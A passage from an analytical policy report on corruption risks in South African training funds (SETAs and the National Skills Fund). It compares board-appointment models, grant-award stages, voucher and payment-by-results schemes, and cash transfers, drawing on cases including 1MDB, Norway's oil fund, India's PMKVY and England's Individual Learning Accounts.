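Nkabane's successor, Buti Manamela, announced new boards in October 2025, and within a year the Auditor-General was asking about those too. Gibson (2026), in *SETA controversy shows why board appointments cannot be a tick-box exercise*, relays media reports of irregularities at 15 SETAs, including incomplete vetting, unverified qualifications, missing or outdated criminal-record checks, and late or missing declarations of interest.

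The department argues that a gap in the law is not a breach of it. This works for qualifications, because the Act sets no minimum level. It partly works for criminal records, because the Act excludes people with certain convictions but does not specify when or how to check. It does not work for declarations of interest, because the Act requires members to declare possible conflicts before they take office and forbids appointing anyone who has not made the necessary disclosure. If the auditors confirm that declarations were missing, the department will have broken existing law.

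According to SAnews, the department made the remaining checks a condition in members' appointment letters. Appointing members first is defensible if the checks take a few weeks and the fund would otherwise have no board. But members can vote on grants in the meantime, and removing a sitting member is much harder than turning down a candidate. The Institute of Directors in South Africa, a professional body, wants all verification done before appointment.

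The dispute has not been clearly resolved. SAnews' *Manamela vows stronger accountability across higher education sector* (2026) reports that by early October the Auditor-General had recommended greater scrutiny of governance and appointments, and that Manamela had promised to work out corrective measures. The recommendation concerns future appointments, and neither side had announced a final conclusion on whether the existing ones were lawful.

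Manamela also reappointed several SETA chief executives in October 2025, for five years. The Economic Freedom Fighters, an opposition party, served him with court papers over this in February 2026 (Daily Maverick, 2026). Critics objected that he had rushed the reappointments, and Parliament of South Africa recorded the committee's view that the need to comply with the law seemed to have been the main reason. At Inseta, the SETA for insurance, the board had no chairperson when it made its recommendation, according to OUTA, the Organisation Undoing Tax Abuse. This need not make the decision unlawful, because the standard constitution lets members choose a temporary chairperson from among themselves. Under the same constitution, the chief executive presides over a new board's first meeting if there is no chairperson yet, which is awkward if the board is discussing that executive's own job.

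### Board members who do business with the fund

Moving seats from the minister to employers and unions would not be enough. In 2011 Blade Nzimande, then the minister, complained that board members at some SETAs had companies that won contracts from the same SETA. SAnews' *Minister quells Seta concerns* (2011) gives no names or amounts, so his complaint does not show how common this was. He also had a reason to make it, since he was defending a plan to reorganise the boards. But the risk is obvious, especially as some boards had as many as 50 members.

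South Africa's *Skills Development Amendment Act* (2011) introduced rules on conflicts of interest, which came into force in May 2012. Members may not do business with their Sector Education and Training Authority (SETA), directly or indirectly, where this creates a conflict. A member who discovers a conflict during a meeting must disclose it and leave the room while the others decide whether he can take part. If he hides it, the proceedings are void, and the board can suspend him from a meeting or disqualify him after a fair process.

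These rules are strict on paper, but the other board members do most of the enforcing. Suppose a board is about to award apprenticeship grants and one member works for an applicant. He declares this and leaves. Several of the remaining members work for companies that will apply next year, and they will want him to treat those applications favorably in return. Nobody has hidden anything or voted on his own grant, yet the large employers can still favor one another. Voiding the proceedings is also a clumsy penalty, because it can cancel a good project along with a corrupt one, and it gives a board that discovers an old conflict a reason to keep quiet.

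A safer arrangement would let employers and unions decide which skills the fund pays for, and have people with no stake in the applications decide who gets the money. A company could still push for a priority that suits it, but only in a public plan that its competitors can read.

### Who could capture each kind of board

A minister who appoints a board alone can act quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame, but the party in power can capture the board by appointing its friends. Nkabane lost her post over her appointments, but only after a public outcry and two months of questions from parliament. A minister who drew less attention and chose less famous candidates might have avoided any consequences.

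A published shortlist with scores would have made the 2025 affair much harder to carry out, because Nkabane would have had to produce scores from a panel that never met. Whoever writes the criteria and picks the scorers can still capture the process, for example by giving heavy weight to experience that only one candidate has. Publishing scores gives losing candidates something to challenge, perhaps in court. It also puts off good candidates who do not want a public rejection, so a fund might publish only the shortlisted candidates' scores.

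Seats reserved for employers and unions bring in people who know the work and can resist a minister. But the biggest companies and the leaders of the biggest unions are best placed to capture these seats. Small firms and unemployed people lose out because they are badly organised and can rarely nominate anyone. The problem would be worse in a fund for AI disruption, since many of the people who need it will no longer have an employer or a union.

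Confirmation by parliament puts candidates through public questioning, but a party with a majority can confirm whomever it likes. If no party has a majority, the parties may share out the seats, which gives each a reason not to scrutinise the others' nominees too closely. Requiring more than a simple majority helps somewhat. South Africa's constitution requires 60 per cent of the National Assembly to support a new Auditor-General, so the largest party usually needs votes from other parties. Parliament could interview candidates for 21 chairperson posts, but hardly for 315 seats.

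Professional trustees, such as experienced investors or accountants with no tie to the sector, suit a fund that mostly holds shares. Whoever selects them can capture the fund, including a company that donates the shares and keeps the right to name trustees. The financial industry can also capture it, since trustees may hire firms they used to work for or hope to join. Professional trustees are also likely to know less than an employer about whether a welding course is any good.

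A mixture is probably best for a training fund. An independent panel, whose members the fund names in advance, would publish a shortlist with scores, and the minister would choose from it and give reasons. Employers and unions would hold a minority of board seats and have no vote on individual grants. A parliamentary committee would question the chairperson before the appointment took effect. Appointments would take months longer than under the present system, so the law would need to let the old board stay on for a short, fixed period.

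### Why 1MDB failed and Norway's fund has held

The Malaysian government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), an investment fund, in 2009. It had a board, outside auditors and a legal duty to keep accounts. But the finance ministry owned it, and Najib Razak was prime minister, finance minister and chairman of its board of advisers at the same time. Its articles also required his written consent for major transactions and for appointing or removing directors.

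In September 2009 the board approved an investment of $1 billion in a joint venture with PetroSaudi, an oil company. Managers instead sent $700 million of it to a company owned by Jho Low, a financier with no official post at the fund. The directors objected afterwards and the chairman resigned within weeks, but the fund went on to borrow billions more. The US Department of Justice later estimated that officials and their associates had misappropriated more than $4.5 billion. Malaysian courts have convicted Najib, who denied wrongdoing, in two cases involving the fund, but the first conviction came only in 2020, two years after he lost an election.

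The directors failed even though they had a formal role. They complained when managers went around them, but the prime minister had power over both groups. Better qualified directors might have objected sooner, but he could have replaced them.

Norway divides control of its Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil and gas income. The finance ministry sets the investment rules and reports to parliament, and a unit of the central bank chooses the investments. Money can leave the fund only through the national budget, which parliament approves. The fund invests only abroad, so a Norwegian politician cannot use it to rescue a local company or reward one owned by a donor. Norway also has a rule that ties withdrawals to the fund's expected real return, which the government now estimates at 3 per cent a year. Governments have withdrawn more in bad years, such as during the pandemic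 in 2020, but they did so openly in a budget.

Norway has had trouble with appointments too. In 2020 the central bank chose Nicolai Tangen, the founder of a hedge fund, to run the country's fund, although his name had not been on the public list of applicants. He also planned to keep his stake in his firm. The bank's supervisory council, which parliament elects, objected to the conflict of interest, and parliament's finance committee backed the council. Tangen gave up the stake before he took charge of the fund. The selection was not very open, but the people who forced this change did not owe their positions to the bank's managers.

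Part of the difference lies outside the funds. Norway had competitive elections, a free press and a capable civil service long before it found oil, and most of its politicians had no urgent need to raid the fund. 1MDB borrowed much of its money, so no existing public savings visibly shrank when the money disappeared. Copying Norway's rules would not automatically give a country any of these conditions.

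### The objection that copied rules will fail

Mushtaq Khan, an economist at SOAS University of London, extends this doubt into a general argument about corruption. In his view, a rule holds only if enough powerful organisations want it enforced. In rich countries, many companies depend on contracts with strangers, so they want courts and regulators that work, and they have the money and influence to press for them. In many poorer countries, the powerful organisations earn much of their income through political connections. They will break a new rule, block its enforcement or use it only against their rivals. Adding an anti-corruption agency or a disclosure form changes little, because the people who would have to act on it gain from not acting.

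Khan recommends looking, sector by sector, for groups that are strong enough to matter and would benefit if people followed the rules, and then designing rules that those groups will defend. In South African training, manufacturers who cannot find enough qualified welders and electricians could be one such group. But a manufacturer that can get its own grant from a badly run SETA may prefer to stay on good terms with the board rather than defend the rules, even if it is short of welders.

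In the Nkabane case, a powerful group wanted the rules enforced, as Khan's argument would predict. Parliament, journalists and a code of ethics did have an effect, but the member of parliament who brought the ethics complaint belonged to the Democratic Alliance, a partner in the governing coalition. The party had threatened to vote against the budget of Nkabane's department while she remained minister. The reported problems with the next set of boards suggest that its interest in enforcement did not extend to ordinary vetting.

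Rules can change what people want, or at least their ability to act on it. A losing candidate who sees the scores, for example, has evidence for a challenge instead of only a suspicion. Rules that go unused for years can also become useful when power changes hands. After Malaysia's government changed in 2018, prosecutors used existing laws against abuse of power and money laundering. The prosecutions came too late to keep most of the money in the fund, but they may deter the next prime minister.

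Khan's argument is also hard to test, because one can always say that a rule worked because some powerful group wanted it, or failed because none did. The argument is useful only if a designer can name the groups beforehand. For each rule, the designer can ask who would notice a breach, whether they would lose anything by it, and whether they could make trouble for the person responsible. If nobody meets all three conditions, the rule will probably fail, and it may be better to give the board less money to award at its own discretion than to write another rule.

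### Warning signs before any money is lost

It is a bad sign if a minister cannot say who assessed the candidates, and this is easy to test because anyone running a real selection can produce a list of panellists, their meeting dates and their notes within a day or two. Nkabane took weeks to produce the names alone. A fund could publish these records with each appointment, along with the date each member declared their interests and passed the checks.

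Vacant posts matter most when a board is making decisions that will bind it for years. A SETA without a chairperson for a month may just be waiting for paperwork, but if it picks a chief executive or awards large grants in that month, those decisions deserve scrutiny. Such decisions also deserve scrutiny when a SETA is under an administrator, who has no colleagues to outvote them. SAnews reports that the construction and services SETAs will be under administrators until 31 January 2027.

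Resignations are harder to interpret, because people leave jobs for many reasons. Senior executives left the SETA for media and information technology in 2026, and Manamela asked the National Skills Authority to look into its governance. He stressed that this was not a finding against anyone, according to SAnews' *MICT SETA governance concerns referred to skills authority* (2026). An outsider can still ask a departing director whether managers carried out the board's decisions. In 1MDB's case, the answer would have been useful in 2009, when most of the losses were still to come.

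Open conflict between a minister and a board can also be hard to interpret. In June 2026 Manamela told Inseta's board to reinstate its chief executive, Gugu Mkhize, whom it had suspended as a precaution during an investigation. The board refused, arguing that he had no power to overrule it and that her return could compromise evidence, according to OUTA's *A governance crisis years in the making*. The board's legal case is plausible, because the Act expressly lets a minister order disciplinary proceedings against an employee but does not expressly let him stop them. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a board is protecting an investigation or removing an executive who gets in its way. The investigation's terms of reference and the name of whoever chose the investigator would help show which.

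Perhaps the most telling sign of capture is that people with no formal post in the fund seem to be making its decisions. Low had no job at 1MDB, and Nkabane's adviser had no legal authority over SETA boards. The amounts at stake were very different, and nobody has shown that the adviser took any money. But in both cases, those legally responsible could later say that somebody else had made the arrangements.

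## Awarding training grants and contracts

A fund's board relies on a recommendation from officials, who should already have checked the applicant, the plan and the price. Board members rarely see a training course themselves, so if the officials skipped those checks or took bribes to pass an applicant, even an honest board can approve a fraudulent grant. Details vary between South African funds, but a discretionary grant usually goes through eight stages: a call for proposals (or an unsolicited proposal), a compliance check, a technical evaluation, due diligence, approval, a first payment, milestone payments and a close-out.

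### From proposal to final report

In a call for proposals, the fund announces what it wants to pay for and sets a deadline. An official can sell advance notice of the call or write the criteria to suit one applicant, and a short deadline then keeps others out. An unsolicited proposal has no competing bids against which to compare its price. The NSF's acting chief executive told parliament that the fund should consider such a proposal only after the minister or the director-general, the department's most senior official, has engaged with it. This may filter out frivolous proposals, but it also favours people who can get a meeting with a minister.

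Some funds have a separate route for ideas that don't fit any call for proposals. LGSETA's *Discretionary Grant Evaluation Template, 2025/2026* (2025), a form from the SETA for local government, describes a special project as "innovative to make greater impact" and asks the evaluator what makes the proposal special. Nearly any proposal could meet that description, so a fund should keep this route open for good new ideas but give it a small budget.

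The compliance check covers yes-or-no matters, such as whether the applicant is a registered company with its taxes in order. LGSETA's 2026/2027 form also requires a training provider's accreditation to be valid at the time of application. A corrupt official can ignore a missing certificate in a friend's application or remove one from a rival's. In Limpopo province, the NSF awarded R33.9 million for farm training to an institution whose accreditation had lapsed, according to Sunday Independent's *Blade Nzimande wants explosive report kept 'confidential'* (2022). The newspaper had obtained a leaked report by Nexus Forensic Services, a private firm hired by the higher education department to investigate ten NSF projects.

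Evaluators then score the need for the training, the method and the price. It is hard to prove that a score was bought, because the evaluator can always defend it as a matter of judgement. But some of the failures Nexus found could have been avoided without any judgement. BusinessLIVE's *Hawks advised to probe graft at 10 projects funded by NSF* reports that the NSF awarded R27 million based on a proposal with "several mathematical errors", and that officials did little to establish whether the ten projects were necessary.

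Due diligence checks whether an application is true. To confirm that an applicant has a training provider, LGSETA's *DG Due Diligence Evaluation Template, 2025/2026* (2025) asks for electronic copies of a signed service agreement and an appointment letter. These documents are useful, but a provider with no classroom or instructors could supply both. Such a provider would find it harder to deceive someone who visited, but a visit takes a day of staff time, which is hard to find at the understaffed NSF.

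The NSF's many layers of approval don't guarantee careful scrutiny. At least ten officials should assess an unsolicited proposal in six stages before it goes to the director-general and, if it costs more than R1 million, to the minister. Blade Nzimande, then the minister, announced in 2021 that he would authorise all contracts above that amount, according to Polity's *Committee calls for forensic investigations into financial administration* (2021). Almost every serious training project exceeds this limit. A minister can't study them all, and each official may assume that somebody else has read the proposal properly. Each additional approver is also another person who could demand a bribe. Other funds have had too little control at this stage. At the construction SETA, a report by the law firm Bowmans identified R870 million in discretionary grants awarded without adequate oversight, according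 to Daily Maverick's *Construction Seta battles under weight of unverifiable grants and unauthorised pay cheques* (2026).

The first payment is probably the riskiest stage, because the fund hands over money before any training takes place. Some advance is reasonable, since a trainer must pay for rent, tools and instructors before the first class, and a small trainer may be unable to borrow. Nexus found that providers commonly moved the money to a second and third account as soon as it arrived, then spent it from there. Daily Maverick reports that Rubicon Communications, a clothing trainer, had spent all of its R2.7 million before the first learner arrived.

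The NSF's agreements required providers to open a dedicated bank account for each grant, which would have made such transfers easier to spot. The Citizen's *R286m is still missing after being given to National Skills Fund projects* reports that almost all the providers under investigation broke this rule. The NSF told members of parliament that rural trainers have trouble opening interest-bearing accounts, but the members dismissed this explanation as inadequate, according to Parliament of South Africa's *Portfolio committee higher education deeply concerned over national skills funds decline*. Even if the explanation is true, the NSF could have paid landlords and equipment suppliers directly.

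After the advance, the provider should get more money only as it reaches milestones, such as enrolling learners or finishing a term. An official can take a bribe to sign off a milestone, or sign off without visiting. Nexus found that the NSF had made payments without checking progress. Some milestones are also easier to check than others. In 2024 the NSF awarded R148 million to Flyfofa Aviation Training for a flying bursary scheme. Sibanyoni (2026), in *Aviation couple milked millions from the National Skills Fund*, describes the scheme as dogged by inflated flying hours. Flying hours are easy to compare with an aircraft's logbook and the airfield's records, but the only record of classroom hours is usually a register that the provider keeps.

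Fingerprint registers can help, but awarding the contract for them also creates a risk of corruption. In 2017, Services SETA gave a consortium a R162 million contract for a biometric system to record attendance and pay stipends. Services SETA paid close to R170 million before cancelling the contract in 2019 for non-performance, according to OUTA, which was investigating alleged corruption in the deal.

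At close-out, the provider accounts for the money and shows that the learners qualified. By then it may have received nearly all of the grant, so it has little reason to cooperate unless it wants another one. A technical college in Port Elizabeth received more than R16 million for an apprenticeship project without submitting its quarterly or close-out reports, and some students told investigators that they had no certificates. One company that Nexus examined passed off people who had trained elsewhere as its own graduates. A fund could hold back a fifth of the grant until it has confirmed the certificates with the issuing body and asked some learners where they trained.

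### PetroSA's R3.49 billion proposal

In May 2024 Lawrence Mulaudzi, a businessman with no post at South Africa's National Skills Fund (NSF), phoned the fund about training artisans at PetroSA, the state oil company. His company, Equator Holdings, had a contract to find up to R22 billion for PetroSA's offshore gas infrastructure, and would lose that contract unless it found a funder by 10 June. On the night of 22 May he sent the NSF a 42-page proposal in both companies' names. amaBhungane, a South African investigative journalism centre, later published an account of these events based on documents and emails.

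The proposal asked for R3,486,795,541 to train 5,500 people: 2,000 apprentices for three years, 1,500 graduates for two years, and 2,000 students who needed two years of practical experience to complete their qualifications. The table uses the budget lines that amaBhungane reported.

| Budget line | Amount | Share of total | Per trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to an offshore platform | R1,218 million | 35% | R221,000 |
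| Monthly stipends | R826 million | 24% | R150,000 |
| Accommodation | R780 million | 22% | R142,000 |
| Training | R363 million | 10% | R66,000 |
| Administration fee | R242 million | 7% | R44,000 |
| Remainder | R58 million | 2% | R11,000 |
| Total | R3,487 million | 100% | R634,000 |

About a tenth of the money was for training. More than three times that amount would have gone to a gas platform 80 kilometres offshore. Equator argued that apprentices would gain experience by helping to refurbish the platform, and that higher gas production would later create jobs for them. The second argument may have some merit, but it would justify almost any industrial subsidy. The first fails because few apprentices could work there, since the platform has a crew of roughly 100 and is reachable only by boat or helicopter.

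An official could have found most of the problems in an afternoon with simple arithmetic. The total works out to R634,000 per trainee, while a three-year apprenticeship as a boilermaker or rigger generally costs around R200,000. The comparison is a little unfair if the usual price leaves out housing and stipends. But even without the platform, the cost is about R413,000 per trainee, and most of the trainees would have stayed for only two years.

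PetroSA's capacity was an even clearer problem. Its head of human capital told colleagues that its training centre could take at most 120 learners a year. At that rate, training 5,500 people would take about 46 years. PetroSA had at other times put its capacity at between 150 and 300 learners a year, but even at 300 the training would take about 18 years. Equator was promising to recruit everyone before the end of 2024.

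The budget also contained arithmetic errors. The separate repairs to the platform added up to R894 million, leaving R324 million unexplained. A stipend of R5,000 a month for 24 months was listed as R132,000 instead of R120,000, which added R24 million to the budget. A later draft corrected some of these mistakes and cut the request to R2.7 billion, but it also cut the number of trainees to 3,500, raising the cost per trainee to R771,000. Checking the arithmetic is useful, but an applicant can correct it without improving the project. It is much harder to correct the cost per trainee or invent a training centre.

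A cap on overheads would not have helped much. The administration fee equalled two-thirds of the training budget, but the platform had made the total so large that the fee was just under 7 per cent of it, below the 7.5 per cent limit for SETA grants.

The NSF never approved or funded the proposal, which it says did not reach the compliance check. Tendani Moila, the official who dealt with Mulaudzi, told Daily Maverick's partner amaBhungane that the fund was interested in PetroSA, a state body with its own training centre. She said she had told both companies at a meeting in Mossel Bay that PetroSA should apply alone and that the NSF would not consider Equator. She also said the fund pays for infrastructure only if it is for education and training.

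Some of the emails are hard to reconcile with her account. She had asked Mulaudzi to arrange a tour of the platform so that the NSF could understand what infrastructure support to give. Two weeks after the visit, he copied her into an email telling PetroSA executives that the funder had a "huge appetite" for the application and had started due diligence. She did not correct him. She says she had already made the position clear in person and had no mandate to respond, because nobody had assigned her to assess the proposal. That is possible, and an official may well show interest in a bad proposal because her fund is under pressure to spend, without expecting anything for herself. The NSF obtained approval in December 2025 to investigate the proposal. Equator declined to comment, and PetroSA did not answer the questions.

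PetroSA's executives did much to stop the deal. The chief executive learned of the plan only when the NSF delegation arrived at his plant, and his staff then pointed out that Equator's contract did not cover training. So we can't tell from this episode whether the NSF's ten assessors would have rejected the proposal. The episode suggests a simple check for joint proposals, telephoning the head of each named organisation before anyone travels to a meeting.

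### What three NSF projects delivered

The Nexus investigation began after the Auditor-General could not trace a large part of the NSF's spending over two years. Masoko, writing for the campaign group Corruption Watch, puts the amount at R2.5 billion, while BusinessLIVE gives almost R5 billion. Nexus's report, finished in March 2022, covered only ten projects worth about R390 million, so it does not show how the rest of the money was spent. In 2025, the president referred ten NSF projects to the SIU (Government Gazette, *Proclamation Notice 253 of 2025*). Molefe's *SIU uncovers millions in questionable skills funding across TVET colleges* reports what the SIU found in three of them.

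| Project | Approved | Paid | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA Holdings, at Ingwe college | R187 million | R133 million | No training of learners, according to the SIU; unfinished buildings |
| Rabbit farm in KwaZulu-Natal | R39.6 million | At least R35.1 million | 43 of 250 learners reportedly trained |
| Emanzini Staffing Solutions | R31.7 million | R26 million | 484 of 488 people trained |

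ADA Holdings was supposed to train artisans around Lusikisiki and Bizana, two poor towns in the Eastern Cape, and to help turn around the local Ingwe college. According to The Citizen, the plan was to train 1,025 people in nine months. The SIU found that ADA had not trained the learners, had left the buildings incomplete and had supplied equipment that did not meet the specifications. About R105 million, nearly four-fifths of what the company received, went to three other companies in which ADA's director was also a member.

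Those transfers are suspicious but don't prove theft. A company can properly hire a sister company as a builder or trainer, and the SIU is still investigating why the money moved. It has appointed a quantity surveyor to work out what the buildings cost. But Nexus had found no bank records, invoices or reports to verify R131.5 million of the spending. The NSF had paid 71 per cent of the grant before anyone established that it had produced almost nothing.

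The rabbit farm started as an unsolicited proposal from a co-operative, which promised a breeding operation with about 10,000 rabbits and an abattoir that could process 96,000 a year. Investigators for Nexus found 450 rabbits and no abattoir. The SIU's investigator told parliament that nobody had bred rabbits there. The company that was supposed to buy the rabbits went into liquidation before delivery. Nexus also found that R35.1 million had been paid out without supporting documents. If the project did train 43 people, training each one cost at least R816,000. Some students told Nexus that they could not use the skills anywhere.

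Press accounts disagree about the size of this project's grant. The Citizen reports R123 million, of which the family behind the co-operative spent R1.6 million on rabbits. The SIU puts the grant at R39.6 million, as does the Nexus report, according to the Sunday Independent. The smaller figure is almost certainly right. The other projects for which the Sunday Independent lists amounts total about R320 million, so a R123 million grant for the rabbit farm would push the total far above the R390 million that BusinessLIVE reports for all ten projects. The Citizen's headline figure of R286 million in missing money seems to include the whole R123 million, and would fall to about R200 million with the SIU's figure.

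Emanzini's case differs from the other two. It had a contract to place 488 people in three provinces, and the SIU accepts that 484 received training, at a cost to the NSF of about R54,000 each. The SIU could not confirm the company's accreditation or verify R3.6 million of the spending, and it found that the director had moved money to other accounts in breach of the agreement. These gaps could conceal fraud, or the company could have done most of the work and kept poor records. Up to 14 per cent of the money is in doubt, compared with nearly all of it at ADA. A fund that puts the same effort into both cases because both are "irregular" will waste investigators' time.

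A few phone calls to learners would have told these cases apart early. If a provider has invented a fifth of its learners, a random sample of 30 names will include at least one fake more than 99 per cent of the time. The caller should get the phone numbers from a source other than the provider, because a dishonest provider can supply friends to answer. With ADA, where the SIU found no training, three or four honest answers would have been enough to justify withholding the next payment.

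### Taking the choice away from officials

One remedy for corrupt awards is to let people choose their own course and have the state pay any approved trainer at a standard rate. Officials then cannot sell awards, because they don't decide who gets them. England tried this with vouchers, and India did something similar on a far larger scale, though its officials kept more control.

The British government introduced Individual Learning Accounts in September 2000. An adult in England could open an account and get a discount on a course, which the trainer claimed back from the state. The discount was 80 per cent of the fee for basic computing and maths courses, up to £200, and 20 per cent for most other courses, up to £100. Trainers had to register, but the government did not check the quality of their teaching. More than 8,500 registered, and people opened about 2.6 million accounts, against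 a target of one million.

Trainers could get hold of account details and, without bribing any official, claim for courses the account holder had never taken. Many victims had no reason to notice, because they lost only a discount they were not planning to use. The government shut the scheme in November 2001, after learning that somebody was offering large numbers of account details for sale. The National Audit Office reported in 2002 that fraud and abuse could amount to £97 million, about a third of the scheme's spending.

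India launched the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), or Prime Minister's Skill Development Scheme, in 2015. It paid training centres a standard fee, mostly for enrolling people and getting them certified, though in later phases part of the fee depended on trainees getting jobs. Officials did not negotiate a price for each project, but they still approved centres and allocated training targets. In December 2025, India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, reported on the scheme's first seven years.

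The auditor examined records for 9.59 million participants and found that 9.07 million, or 94.5 per cent, had no usable bank account number. The field was blank or contained zeros or "null". Among the rest, 12,122 account numbers appeared more than once, covering 52,381 people. The auditor also found closed training centres, and the same photographs submitted as evidence for different people. More than a third of its emails to participants bounced. Only 171 people replied, and 131 of those replies came from a shared address or the training companies' own addresses.

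The ministry said it had relaxed the requirement for bank details because centres had trouble filling in the field, and that it could pay people through accounts linked to Aadhaar, India's national identity number. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the blanks, and the 9 million people without bank details were not necessarily invented. But payments had gone through for only about 18 per cent of participants, so the link to Aadhaar was not a working substitute. Neither the national auditor nor the ministry could say how many of the trainees were real. Official records showed that 41 per cent of the 5.6 million people certified in the scheme's job-focused parts were in work, but those records had the same weaknesses.

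Both schemes removed some opportunities for officials to take bribes. But they paid trainers without verifying their claims, which were too small and numerous to check by hand. One bad decision on a large discretionary grant can lose R130 million, while a voucher scheme loses a similar amount through hundreds of thousands of false claims. False claims are easier to prevent with software, if the fund sets it up before it starts paying. For example, learners could confirm each claim with a code on their phones, and the system could stop a new trainer from claiming for thousands of people in its first month. Voucher schemes also need someone to inspect the trainers, and choosing the inspectors again gives an official a chance to take bribes, although the choice is worth less than a R187 million grant.

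Even when a voucher scheme is free of corruption, people still have to choose a course. A laid-off bookkeeper may not know which skills will be worth having in three years, and trainers will advertise heavily to win her voucher. Published figures on what former learners earn would help, but new courses don't have them yet.

### Paying for jobs instead of courses

A trainer has little to gain from inventing learners or running useless courses if it earns most of its fee only when a learner gets and keeps a job. The fund can check employment against tax or unemployment insurance records, which come from employers rather than the trainer. These checks would have exposed ADA and the rabbit farm, and under a strict version of this payment rule, the fund would have paid them almost nothing.

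Trainers have gamed such contracts, most crudely by inventing the job. In 2015 an English court sentenced ten former employees of A4e, a company that helped unemployed people find work, over a fraud worth nearly £300,000. They had made up files and forged signatures to claim for jobs that they had not helped people get. Checking claims against tax records makes this harder, though a trainer can still pay a friendly employer to put a learner on the payroll until the fund has paid.

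Some ways of gaming a training fund are legal. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a large American programme of the 1980s and 1990s, the government rewarded local agencies for the share of participants who had jobs when they formally left the programme. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies timed the recording of departures to improve their scores, and that this made the training less effective. A fund can prevent this by setting, when each participant enrols, the date on which their employment will be measured.

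It is harder to stop trainers from choosing the people who are easiest to place. A trainer paid per job placement will prefer a young graduate who would probably have found work anyway over a 55-year-old clerk who has never had to retrain. The fund then pays for results that the training did not cause. Britain's Work Programme, which began in 2011, tried to prevent this by paying more for people who were harder to place, but the National Audit Office found in 2014 that contractors had cut their planned spending on harder-to-help groups by more than half since bidding. A higher payment does not help if the contractor thinks it will probably fail to place the person and get nothing.

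Payment by results also shuts out small trainers, even good ones. If a college spends R50,000 on each of 100 learners over a year, and 40 per cent of its fee depends on learners still having a job six months after the course, it has to wait 18 months from the start for R2 million of the R5 million it has spent. A large company can borrow that money, but a rural trainer may go bankrupt even while its graduates are doing well. Companies needed an annual turnover of at least £20 million to win a main Work Programme contract. Smaller organisations could work as subcontractors, but the main contractor chose them, so a private company gained the discretion that the fund used to have.

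If AI reduces hiring across a whole occupation, even an excellent course will lead to few jobs, and a trainer paid for job placements will bear a loss that it could neither predict nor prevent. Trainers would respond by charging more for the risk or refusing to teach anything new. Tying a smaller share of the fee to job placements, perhaps 20 per cent, and the rest to attendance and independent exams would keep some of the incentive without bankrupting trainers in a recession. The examiner should not depend on the trainer for work, because an examiner who does can sell passes.

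### Formulas, cost ceilings and open records

Formula grants, such as South Africa's mandatory grants, are the hardest for politicians to steer, so they suit routine training by existing employers. They do little for people without a job, however, and a formula that pays per learner encourages claims for fake learners. Mabena (2026), in *Seta funds exposed to risk as audit flags dodgy ID numbers*, reports doubtful identity numbers at the SETA for education and training, where 2,869 employers received grants. A fund can check identity numbers against the population register before paying, which is much cheaper than investigating claims later.

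A cost ceiling sets the most that a fund will pay per learner for each type of course. It would have stopped the PetroSA proposal at the first reading. The ceiling has to cover the whole grant, because if it limits only tuition, an applicant can move the excess to accommodation or equipment. Ceilings tend to become the standard price, since a trainer who could teach for R150,000 has no reason to ask for less than a ceiling of R200,000 if nobody is competing. They can also exclude people who cost more to teach, such as learners with disabilities or those in remote areas. A sensible rule would let the fund exceed the ceiling if it published the reason and a second team that had not handled the application agreed. Buildings should go through a separate budget with its own engineers, so that nobody can hide construction costs in a training grant.

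Publishing contract data lets outsiders do some of the checking. In *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement*, Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues (2020) studied some 3.5 million government contracts in Europe and found that publishing information before an award reduced the number of contracts with only one bidder, a common warning sign of corruption. Publishing it afterwards had much less effect, probably because competitors can only bid if they learn of a tender in time. A training fund could therefore publish every unsolicited proposal for a month before assessing it, and invite others to offer the same training for less. Applicants will object that rivals could steal their ideas, so the fund could keep teaching materials confidential and publish only the price, the number of learners, the location and the names of everyone who would receive the money.

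For grants already under way, the most useful record is a fairly short list of how much the fund approved, how much it has paid, and how many people have started, finished and found work. With those figures online, a journalist in Lusikisiki could have compared R133 million in payments with some half-built classrooms without needing a leaked report. Publishing the figures would not by itself stop the next payment. Someone at the fund also needs the power to withhold it, and a reason to do so when the provider has friends on the board.

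## Paying cash to people directly

A fund that pays people cash doesn't have to choose training providers or inspect their courses. Advocates of an equal payment to everyone, including those who want AI companies to finance a basic income, often argue that it is harder to capture than training grants. Officials have fewer decisions to sell, since nobody scores proposals or assesses need. Everybody knows the correct amount, so an official can't quietly hand over less. If payments go missing, many people notice and have a reason to complain.

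The argument is mostly right about petty theft from real recipients, but it is weaker on payments to invented recipients and on the few large decisions that somebody still has to make.

### What equal cash does and doesn't prevent

When a fund pays every eligible person the same amount, officials no longer have to decide who deserves money, but they still have to decide whether each recipient is a real person, an adult and a resident of the country. A clerk can take bribes for these decisions too, though each is worth far less than a large training grant. The more valuable decisions are who gets the contracts to build the list of recipients and deliver the money. Those contracts grow in value as the fund pays more people.

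Knowing the amount they are owed protects real recipients from underpayment, because someone who expects R1,000 and gets R900 knows that R100 is missing. It does not expose ghost beneficiaries, who can collect the right amount every month without anyone becoming suspicious. The amount also has to be simple enough for recipients to check. If a benefit depends on last year's wages, the correct figure differs from person to person, and many recipients could not work out their own.

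People notice when their own money doesn't arrive, but nobody reports a missing payment when the recipient is fictitious, and eligible people who were never listed may not know they qualify. People who do notice a missing payment also need to be able to complain to someone other than the official who took it.

### The five steps of a payment

A cash fund needs a register, the list of people it may pay. An official can add invented people, leave dead people on it, enter one person twice, or charge real people for a place. Politicians can also fight over who keeps the list. In July 2023 Nigeria's National Economic Council, which includes the state governors, rejected the national register of poor households as unreliable and wanted the states to build their own. The governors may have been right about the register's quality, but the change would also have given each of them a say in who counted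 as poor.

The next step is an identity check, to confirm that the person claiming the money is the person on the register. A dishonest official can let an impostor through, or demand a bribe from a labourer whose fingerprints are too worn to match.

Somebody then turns the register into a payment list with a name, an amount and an account number on each line. A thief at this step can divert a real person's money in a few seconds by changing the account number, which leaves the totals unchanged.

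The transfer goes through a bank, a mobile phone company or an agent who carries cash. The agent can keep part of it, and a lender with access to the account can deduct a supposed repayment before the recipient gets the money.

Complaints are the last step. If they go to the local office that runs the register, people may stay quiet for fear of losing future payments, and officials can charge for correcting their own mistakes.

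Wrongful inclusion means paying someone who is not entitled, either a ghost or a real person who does not qualify, and wrongful exclusion means failing to pay someone who is entitled. Stricter checks usually reduce wrongful inclusion but increase wrongful exclusion. A fund's accounts make stricter checks look better than they are, because payments that eligible people never received appear as savings.

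### Fixed pensions and variable wages in Andhra Pradesh

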